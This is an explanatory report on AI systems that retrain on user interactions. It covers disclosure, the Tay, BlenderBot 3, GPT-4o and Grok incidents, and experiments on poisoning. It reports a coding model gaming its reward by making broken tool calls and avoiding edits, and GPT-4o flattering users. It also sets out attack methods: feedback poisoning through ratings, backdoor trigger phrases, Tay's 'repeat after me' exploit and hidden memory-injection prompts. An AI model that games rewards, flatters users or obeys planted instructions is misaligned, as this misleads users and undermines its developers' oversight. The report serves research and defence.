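# Disclosure and accountability rules for AI systems that retrain on public interactions

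## How deployed models learn from the people who use them

Companies that develop AI chatbots and coding assistants often train later versions on people's conversations with those products and the ratings people give the answers. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations this way unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A person who corrects a chatbot may therefore slightly affect what a later version tells other people. This mostly improves the product, but it also lets a group of people acting together try to shift how the model behaves for everyone, whether as a prank, a protest or a fraud.

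This kind of training raises two questions for law and policy: what developers must or should tell the public about it, and who is responsible for the harm when users acting together change a model's behaviour. The answers to both depend on how the training works.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training sets the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program compares them with real text, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over millions of sentences until the predictions become good. Because "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, the choice of word remains partly random.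 The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, so a different answer alone does not prove that the model has changed.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, while others, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, measure whether users like it.

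### From the chat window to a new version

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give, gets a wrong figure, replies with the right one and clicks thumbs down. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each describe different parts of what can happen next, and their practices differ.

The user's settings first determine whether a conversation can be used for training, though a rating can override them. At OpenAI, a thumbs down may send the whole conversation to training even if the user has opted out. Developers then filter the data. Anthropic unlinks chats from user IDs and uses software to remove or obscure sensitive data, according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a separate model that OpenAI trained to recognise personal information.

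A human reviewer may then read the chat. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers see a subset of conversations, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. The tenant's complaint can thus affect the model's weights in two ways. A reviewer's corrected answer can become an example for supervised fine-tuning, and the thumbs down can serve as a negative reward signal for the original answer.

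Before releasing an updated model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try the model by hand, and A/B tests it with a small number of users, comparing their ratings and habits with those of people using the existing version. Users' approval can therefore influence both the model's training and the decision to release it. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B testers liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some of its experts felt that something was off. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

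### Three routes to a changed model

The tenant's chat took the slow route, periodic retraining in batches, in which the developer collects data, trains the model, freezes its weights and releases it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi observe in *Position* (2026) that most developers of large language models work this way and release new models every few months. A conversation can be used for training long after it takes place, since Anthropic, for example, keeps data for up to five years if the user allows training (*Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025).

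Near-continuous updating shortens the wait to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes how the company, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of working programmers. Software in the editor records what users do with Composer's output. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs its test suites to check for regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. Each round takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

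Cursor retrains quickly because its method works best when users' reactions concern the model being trained. Once the weights change, earlier reactions describe a previous version. Behdin and colleagues report that Tab, an older Cursor product that suggests a programmer's next edit, has an even shorter cycle of one and a half to two hours, on more than 400 million requests a day. They want far more systems to work this way because the world keeps changing after release and a model that isn't updated can only fall behind. Composer's measured gains were modest. In a live test on version 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

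Jackson and colleagues also report two failures that arose without hostile users. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the call was invalid. The model was therefore never penalized for a broken call, and it learned to make them on tasks where it would probably fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward had no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. They argue that real users, who want their work done, expose such tricks sooner than a simulation would. That is plausible for broken code, which a programmer notices at once, but much less so for flattery, which users in OpenAI's test liked.

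The remaining route is a context change, which leaves the weights alone and alters what the model reads when it answers. The model may read the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), notes about the user saved in a memory, documents, and search results. Google bases some of Gemini's answers on its search results, so a group that gets its web pages into those results may change what the chatbot tells people without contributing to its training. Agents can also improve at a job through context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports experiments on agents with frozen weights that rely on a memory and on feedback after each task. In its weakest form, this feedback is a single bit indicating whether the database ended in the right state.

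A new system prompt changes the model's context for everyone who uses the product, whereas a correction typed into one chat lasts only as long as that chat. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can adapt to such a correction immediately, but without a lasting update, the improvement is lost once the feedback is no longer in the context.

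### Why developers want the data

Much recent research tries to turn those passing corrections into permanent ones. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as a lesson in hindsight. Call the conversation so far *x*, the model's answer *y* and the user's follow-up *o*. The model computes the probability of each token of its answer twice, once as it originally stood and once with the follow-up added to the prompt. The training signal for the *i*-th token is the logarithm of the ratio:

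A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here π stands for the model's probabilities and y_<i for the tokens before the *i*-th. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely given the complaint. Their signal is therefore negative, and training makes them rarer. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

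The method needs no ratings or paid annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a benchmark of answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a benchmark of instruction following. With a random, unfiltered sample of conversations, the gains were smaller and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study with programmers at Tencent Cloud, shows the commercial appeal more clearly. The system takes the code in place when a programmer moves on, regardless of what the model had suggested. A second model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and the system trains the first model to produce it. Programmers accepted 25.7% of the model's suggestions before this training and 35.7% after it.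 Users can therefore train a model just by correcting its code.

Deciding how widely to apply a lesson is harder. A factual correction should apply to everyone, but a request for a kitchen analogy suits only some readers. Li and colleagues sort each piece of feedback into general fixes, conditional refinements and material to ignore, because a training process that treats all feedback alike can make one person's preference the default for everyone.

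Malicious feedback is even harder to identify. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. When they reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preferences. That model learned from only one user, whereas in a public product, feedback from millions of others would dilute each user's influence. Experiments are needed to determine how much this dilution protects against feedback poisoning, the deliberate feeding of misleading ratings or conversations into training.

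### Detection, reversal and proof

Whoever holds the text can detect a context change fairly easily by asking the same question several times with and without the suspect instruction or memory and comparing the answers. With batch retraining, a developer can compare the old and new versions, and so can outsiders while both remain available. A bad change can still get through. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the problem became clear only after two days of public use. With near-continuous updating, outsiders have little to compare because a version may be replaced the same day. The developer can compare versions, but when a model drifts through many small changes, each one may look harmless.

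Ways of reversing a change differ just as much. In the April 2025 episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which softened the behaviour quickly, and on Monday began to restore the old weights, which took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights discards the whole update, including the good parts. A developer that updates every few hours may also have to give up every improvement made since the trouble began, because each version trains on reactions to the one before it. No company routinely offers to remove a single conversation from a trained model. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who withdraws permission keeps old chats out of future training, but the data stay in models already trained and in training that has already started.

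Proof is the hardest of the three. A person harmed by an answer would need to know which version of the model produced it, what text that version had been given, whether users' data had changed its weights, and whose data it was. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. Unlinking chats from accounts protects privacy but may make a coordinated group harder to trace. Even full access may not establish the cause. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment that several changes, including the thumbs signal, "may have played a part". A system prompt's role should be easier to prove, since the prompt is text that someone can produce. But when xAI blamed a prompt for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the offending sentence did not appear in the company's published history of prompts.

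### The parties, and what disclosure can mean

Five parties recur in disputes of this kind. The developer trains the model and chooses the reward signals. A model can have more than one developer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. A deployer, as the EU AI Act defines it, uses an AI system in a professional capacity, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website, and may not know whose conversations shaped the weights. Ordinary users supply most of the data, usually without thinking about its effect on others. A coordinated group deliberately tries to affect others by supplying data or text for the model to read. The injured third party, such as a shopkeeper whom a chatbot falsely describes as a swindler, may never have used the product or agreed to its terms.

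"Disclosure" can mean answering any of several questions, and a company may answer one well and neglect the rest. Privacy policies usually address whether the company trains on conversations. A second question is when the model changes. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Jackson and colleagues report how often Cursor updates its model, but a programmer still cannot tell from this which version wrote a given piece of code. A third question is how the company turns chats into changes in the model's weights, including whether people read the chats and how heavily a thumbs down counts relative to other signals.

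How training on user interactions changed a model is the question that matters most to someone the model has harmed, and it takes the most work to answer. OpenAI admitted that it had disclosed too little about the April changes in its release notes, and promised to explain the known limitations of future updates. Cursor's figures on surviving edits and dissatisfied messages are a partial answer, averaged over all users and tasks. To find out how one group of users had changed the model, a developer would have to train it again without that group's data and compare the two versions.

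## Incidents in which users changed a public AI system

Only one of the four best-known incidents offers good evidence that users' input changed a model's weights. In that case, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering, the users meant no harm. Microsoft's Tay (2016) mostly repeated text on command. Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022) had not yet trained on its public conversations when it made offensive remarks. xAI attributed Grok's posts praising Hitler (2025) to instructions and to other posts that Grok had read. How users influenced a system matters for responsibility, because a company can hardly blame them for training a model if their input was not used to train it.

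### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and they expected it to learn more language from its conversations. Within 16 hours Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times. Many of the tweets were racist or otherwise abusive, Twitter users were protesting, and Microsoft took the bot offline.

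Some of the users had coordinated on the message board 4chan. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author searched 4chan for traces of the episode, dates the first thread about Tay to 11:00 that Wednesday. For almost six hours, people there baited the bot more or less at random, without much success. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

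A command like this does not necessarily change the model. The blogger first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after looking for an example and finding none. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) agrees, but adds that the command does not explain all of the nasty tweets.

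Reporters kept returning to a single tweet. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but the tweet is thin evidence of that. Exploring Possibility Space says it looked like the ordinary output of a program that strings together associated words from a large body of text.

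In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity argues that the chatbot Tay was toxic before its public release. Many of the replies that drew the most attention were almost exact repeats of older messages, and one apparently witty answer duplicated a reply from a month earlier. Smerity thinks Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all, but had no access to its code, so the question remains open. It is well documented that Tay repeated text on command, but not that it learned from users while it was online.

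Microsoft was in a position to explain Tay's tweets, but its statements differed on the cause. One, which Snopes (2016) quoted, described Tay as a machine learning project and attributed the tweets to learning. Another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He admitted a "critical oversight" and wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify.

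The fullest later account is Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018), which draws on an interview with Microsoft's research director, Eric Horvitz. Horvitz had asked his staff what went wrong, and they found that the team had overlooked basic precautions. Tay had no safeguards on the data it would absorb and build on, although cruder chatbots usually had a list of forbidden words. This suggests that Microsoft meant Tay to learn from users, but it does not establish that such learning produced the tweets.

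Poisoning became the standard explanation for Tay's behavior anyway. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, cites Tay as proof that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. If the "repeat after me" explanation is right, a rule requiring Microsoft to disclose how it trained on conversations would not have exposed the command, but ordinary testing before release might have.

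Tay also harmed people who had no part in the prank. Prompted by another user, it tweeted an insult at Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, who posted a screenshot. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. It then accidentally re-released the bot on 30 March (Ethics Unwrapped, *AI Trust Case Study 1*, 2025). Tay posted about drugs, got stuck repeating itself to more than 200,000 followers, and went offline again. Its successor, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion.

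### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, as a research demo to collect conversations for training. Three days later, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. As with Tay, users appeared to have corrupted a bot that learned from them.

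Users' conversations did not retrain BlenderBot 3 during its first weekend of public use. In a footnote to the technical report, *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) state that training takes place in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The bot therefore made that weekend's remarks with the weights Meta had released. The remarks more likely came from the model's training text, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions, and from the results of web searches, which the bot could use in its replies. Users who goaded the bot also supplied context for its replies.

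Meta kept the BlenderBot 3 demo running after the bot gave offensive replies. In a note of 8 August in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), its research director Joelle Pineau called the replies painful to see but defended public demos as necessary. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages, and they had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate. Pineau also noted that everyone who used the demo had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. This term lets the company blame users, but it doesn't help third parties whom the bot insults.

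Meta later retrained the bot on its conversations with the public. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of these conversations, from August to November 2022, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. They estimated that about 30% of participants were testing the bot's limits or sending it toxic messages.

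They then checked the quality of users' feedback by having three paid crowdworkers judge each of a sample of the bot's messages. The workers agreed with most of the praise but with much less of the criticism:

| Users' verdict on the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No feedback | 82.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
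| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% |

Trolls who flag good replies to confuse the training seem to explain little of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers approved of 50.0% of the replies that users flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations, and 44.0% in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations may be genuine. Well-meaning users give doubtful ratings nearly as often as hostile users do, and they outnumber them. A developer who searches for bad ratings will therefore mostly find ordinary users.

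Meta's researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good, and removed users whose ratings disagreed with its predictions too often. This filter raised the program's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%, whereas training on paid workers' judgements instead gave an accuracy of 88.8%.

The results of retraining depended on how the developer used the conversations. In trials on a smaller version of the bot, training it to imitate what users had typed cut the estimated share of good replies from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from the best reward model raised the share to 90.4%. But in the most hostile conversations, the second version gave safe replies only 59.8% of the time, against 64.2% for the original. After the researchers added examples of when to change the subject politely and when not to, the safe share rose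 to 99.6% with hardly any loss of quality. So a developer can learn from a partly hostile public without producing another Tay, but a rising approval score can hide a decline in other qualities, such as safety.

Meta also published more than 353,000 of the conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from people who had agreed to share them, according to ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Outsiders can therefore repeat the analysis. OpenAI released no comparable data with its explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

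### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made its model sycophantic. After users complained, the company had restored the older version by about 29 April. The product had 500 million weekly users.

The new reward signal was based on ratings from users who clicked thumbs up or down, as the product invited them to, without any organized effort. The company says the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

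OpenAI gave no figure for the weight of the thumbs signal, but simple arithmetic shows why the weight matters. Suppose training adds up two scores, with *w* as the share that goes to users' ratings:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × ratings score

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight *w* of 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real system combines many more signals, but the developer's choice of *w* can change which answer training favours even when every user rates honestly.

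OpenAI's two explanations also leave it unclear how much user ratings counted before the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the withdrawal, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models' behaviour, and says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second post, published on 2 May, describes the thumbs data as an extra signal introduced with this update. Both accounts can be true if earlier models used the ratings less directly, but neither post makes clear what changed.

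OpenAI did not show that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that OpenAI blamed overtraining on thumbs reactions, but OpenAI's own wording was less firm. OpenAI's account is still much better evidence than exists for Tay, because the company held the records and had little to gain from admitting that its choice of reward had probably made the model worse.

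The consequences were mostly voluntary promises by OpenAI. The company said it would announce every update to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain known limitations. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and treat problems of personality or honesty as reasons to stop a launch even when user tests look good. When using feedback, it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither post committed the company to publishing how much weight it gives to ratings, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

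### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg mocked children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp, Grok responded with an antisemitic line about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler".

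xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. It published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought back a set of old instructions, and they stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI says it noticed the trouble on the morning of 8 July, which means that Grok went on replying for hours after the company knew.

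To find the cause, xAI ran experiments with and without particular instructions and settled on three. Grok had been instructed not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI says that together these instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI also said in the same statement that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

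By this account, users affected Grok through the posts it read, and retraining played no part. A troll's post could set the tone of Grok's reply in that thread, but only xAI's instructions could make Grok so receptive in every thread at once. On 9 July, Musk had put more of the blame on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the Nazi references, as Engadget notes, appeared without any prompting.

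xAI's account also calls for some caution. Over the preceding weekend, the company had openly instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The day before xAI published its explanation, Czopek linked the posts to that instruction, which was not among the three lines xAI later blamed. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that one sentence of instruction can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Grok's weights may also have mattered, because an instruction can only draw out what a model is already able to say. xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, so some of what it could say came from the public, months or years earlier.

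In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts for public scrutiny, after someone at the company changed the instructions and Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" into unrelated conversations. But Willison found that in July the published history was missing the sentence about offending people. A company can publish the file it considers the prompt while other code adds instructions that outsiders can't see.

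On 21 June, Musk asked X users to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found replies claiming that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. If xAI trained on such replies without checking them, it would be hard to call the result an attack, since the developer had asked for the material.

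xAI apologized, removed the old code and published the new prompt. Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting its president. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her departure the same week. She did not mention Grok and had reportedly been planning to leave for months. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on schedule on 9 July. Court cases over other statements by Grok raise separate questions of defamation.

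### Hidden instructions in assistants' memories

Microsoft later reported that companies have been hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to save a lasting note in the assistant's memory, such as one to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found free tools that make the technique easy to copy.

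The model's weights do not change, and each click can affect only one person's assistant. Many clicks could still produce something close to a general bias, and a user who asks for health or money advice weeks later may not know why the assistant mentions a certain firm. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not show how often the notes were saved or changed a recommendation. They do show a commercial motive, which was absent from the Tay and GPT-4o incidents and gives sellers good reason to avoid the kind of output that made Tay famous.

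### What case reports miss

The incidents above became known because they were easy to recognize. Tay and Grok praised Hitler on public networks where anyone could take a screenshot. GPT-4o flattered users in private chats, but the flattery was so crude and reached so many people at once that users began comparing their experiences. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, probably no one would have complained. A small shift in how a model describes a company, a medicine or a political party would be even harder to notice.

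These cases do not show how often users shift a model. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many retrained versions companies released and how many of them changed in ways that users' data explains. Collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on press coverage, so they mostly record incidents that journalists chose to cover. The BlenderBot figures come closest to measuring the rate, but they count hostile conversations, most of which had no effect on other users.

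A count of known poisoning cases could also be too high, since it would probably include Tay, which may never have learned anything from the people who were baiting it. None of these incidents is a known case of a hostile group retraining a major chatbot through its ratings. That could be because it is difficult, or because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary update.

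## Experiments on how few users can shift a model

Experiments give some idea of how hard it would be for a hostile group to retrain a chatbot through its ratings. In the laboratory, a few hundred misleading examples were enough to change small models, and adding honest examples protected them surprisingly little. But the changes were often narrow. For example, a model might pick a false statement from two options and still answer an open question correctly. None of the researchers tried to poison a public chatbot.

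### A simulated user with a rating button

The most direct test is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), from MIT. It simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could choose only what to ask and how to rate the answers. The model writes every answer, so the attacker cannot insert text into the training data and can only reward false answers that the model produces. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, trained the model on both, and then tested it on ordinary questions.

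The experiments used three kinds of bad answer: claims about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary animal; plausible but false financial news; and computer code that skips a standard security check. In some tests the model chose between a good answer and a bad one, and in others it wrote its own answer, which a second model judged.

| Bad answer | Test | Poisoned examples | Share of bad answers after training |
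|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) |
| False financial news | Two options | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ones | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented facts | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

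The range in the first row covers two versions of the attack. In all three areas, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

The open-ended result for code is the most worrying in practice, because programmers use the code an assistant writes and seldom see a safer version beside it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was an easier target because the model could already write both the safer and the less safe version. Training only had to change which one it produced more often, whereas an invented fact had to displace something the model had learned.

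### Where the attack was weak

A model that guesses at random between two options picks the false one half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% means the model lost its preference for the truth, which is serious, but did not clearly adopt the falsehood. The 65% result is stronger evidence that it did. In the financial test, the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before any poisoning, so poisoning accounts for only part of the 73%.

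Free text was much harder to influence. Even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model still gave its original answers to open questions about invented facts and financial news. The 16% result came from a preliminary run in which the attacker supplied half of all the feedback, an implausible share for a popular product.

Hillel and colleagues also ran a version in which they put the false answers about invented things directly into the training data, which users cannot do. With the same 200 examples in 2,000, the model then gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. Training on ratings can evidently teach a model new falsehoods. The simulated user had less effect because it had so little control over the text.

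The training method mattered too. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. When the researchers switched to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they reported 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. These figures are far lower than the KTO results, although the researchers call the effects comparable. A developer's choice of method may therefore determine whether such an attack is worth attempting.

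All the retrained models were open models with about 7 billion weights, much smaller than those behind the main chatbots. Hillel and colleagues confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5 could be led to produce the false answers, but they could not retrain it on the ratings. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards outsiders cannot evaluate, and say they contacted the major developers about the weakness.

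### Why more honest users may not help

In the financial news test, the attack still worked when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. This casts doubt on the idea that honest feedback from a large user base dilutes the influence of a few hostile users. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples may succeed because they all push the model in the same direction on one subject, such as an obscure company. On their account, most honest feedback concerns other subjects, such as recipes or cover letters, and so does little to counteract them.

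Stronger evidence comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, which taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the trigger made the models produce harmless gibberish.

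The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the share of poisoned text determined whether the attack worked, the largest models should have been much harder to poison.

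Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers use conversations. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

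If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a large user base offers less protection than it seems to, because honest ratings may do little to offset misleading ones in the training data. It can still help if the developer trains on only a sample of the ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 misleading ratings are enough to shift a model. If the developer trains on every rating, a group needs to submit only 250, whether honest users submit a million or a billion. But a developer that draws a random million from a billion ratings uses only one in a thousand, so the group would have to submit about 250,000 to get 250 of them into training.

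These findings are a limited guide to chatbots that learn from users. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, as someone might on a public website, which gave them more control than a rating button would. Honest data also almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor. An attacker trying to change what a model tells everyone about a well-known politician would have to compete with a great deal of other text. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether any would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product.

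### Groups that shift a model for their own benefit

Coordinated influence need not be malicious. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) start from gig workers, whose pay and visibility depend on platform algorithms they have little power over individually. They also mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform's ranking does not count the share as approval of the original. In their theory, members of a group agree to alter their data in the same way, and the firm trains on everyone's data as usual. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "decidedly not adversarial" because people are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's.

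In the simplest case, the firm trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, and the group wants it to give a chosen label to anything that carries a certain signal. The signal might be an unusual way of formatting a résumé, and the label "qualified". If members can alter both the résumés and the labels in the training data, and the firm's program learns perfectly, the group's success rate *S* has a guaranteed minimum:

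S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the population, and ξ is how often the signal already occurs in ordinary data. Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data favours some other label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose Δ is 1. If one résumé in a thousand already has the unusual formatting, a group of about 1% can count on a success rate of 90%. If one in ten has it, the group needs half the population for the same guarantee. (A correction that Hardt and colleagues made in 2024 concerns programs that learn imperfectly, which this version of the formula leaves out.)

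The formula uses shares, but it is compatible with the finding that counts matter, because the share the group needs falls towards zero as the signal becomes rarer. The extreme case is a trigger phrase that no honest text contains, where the group needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. The theory covers classifiers, so its formula can't give a figure for a chatbot, but it suggests that small groups will have most influence on subjects that other users rarely discuss.

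Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each one with IT skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, a group that could change both the résumés and their tags succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. A group that could change only the text needed a few hundred. When the researchers scrambled some of the other tags to weaken the competing evidence, smaller groups succeeded, as the theory predicts. Better-trained models were easier to influence.

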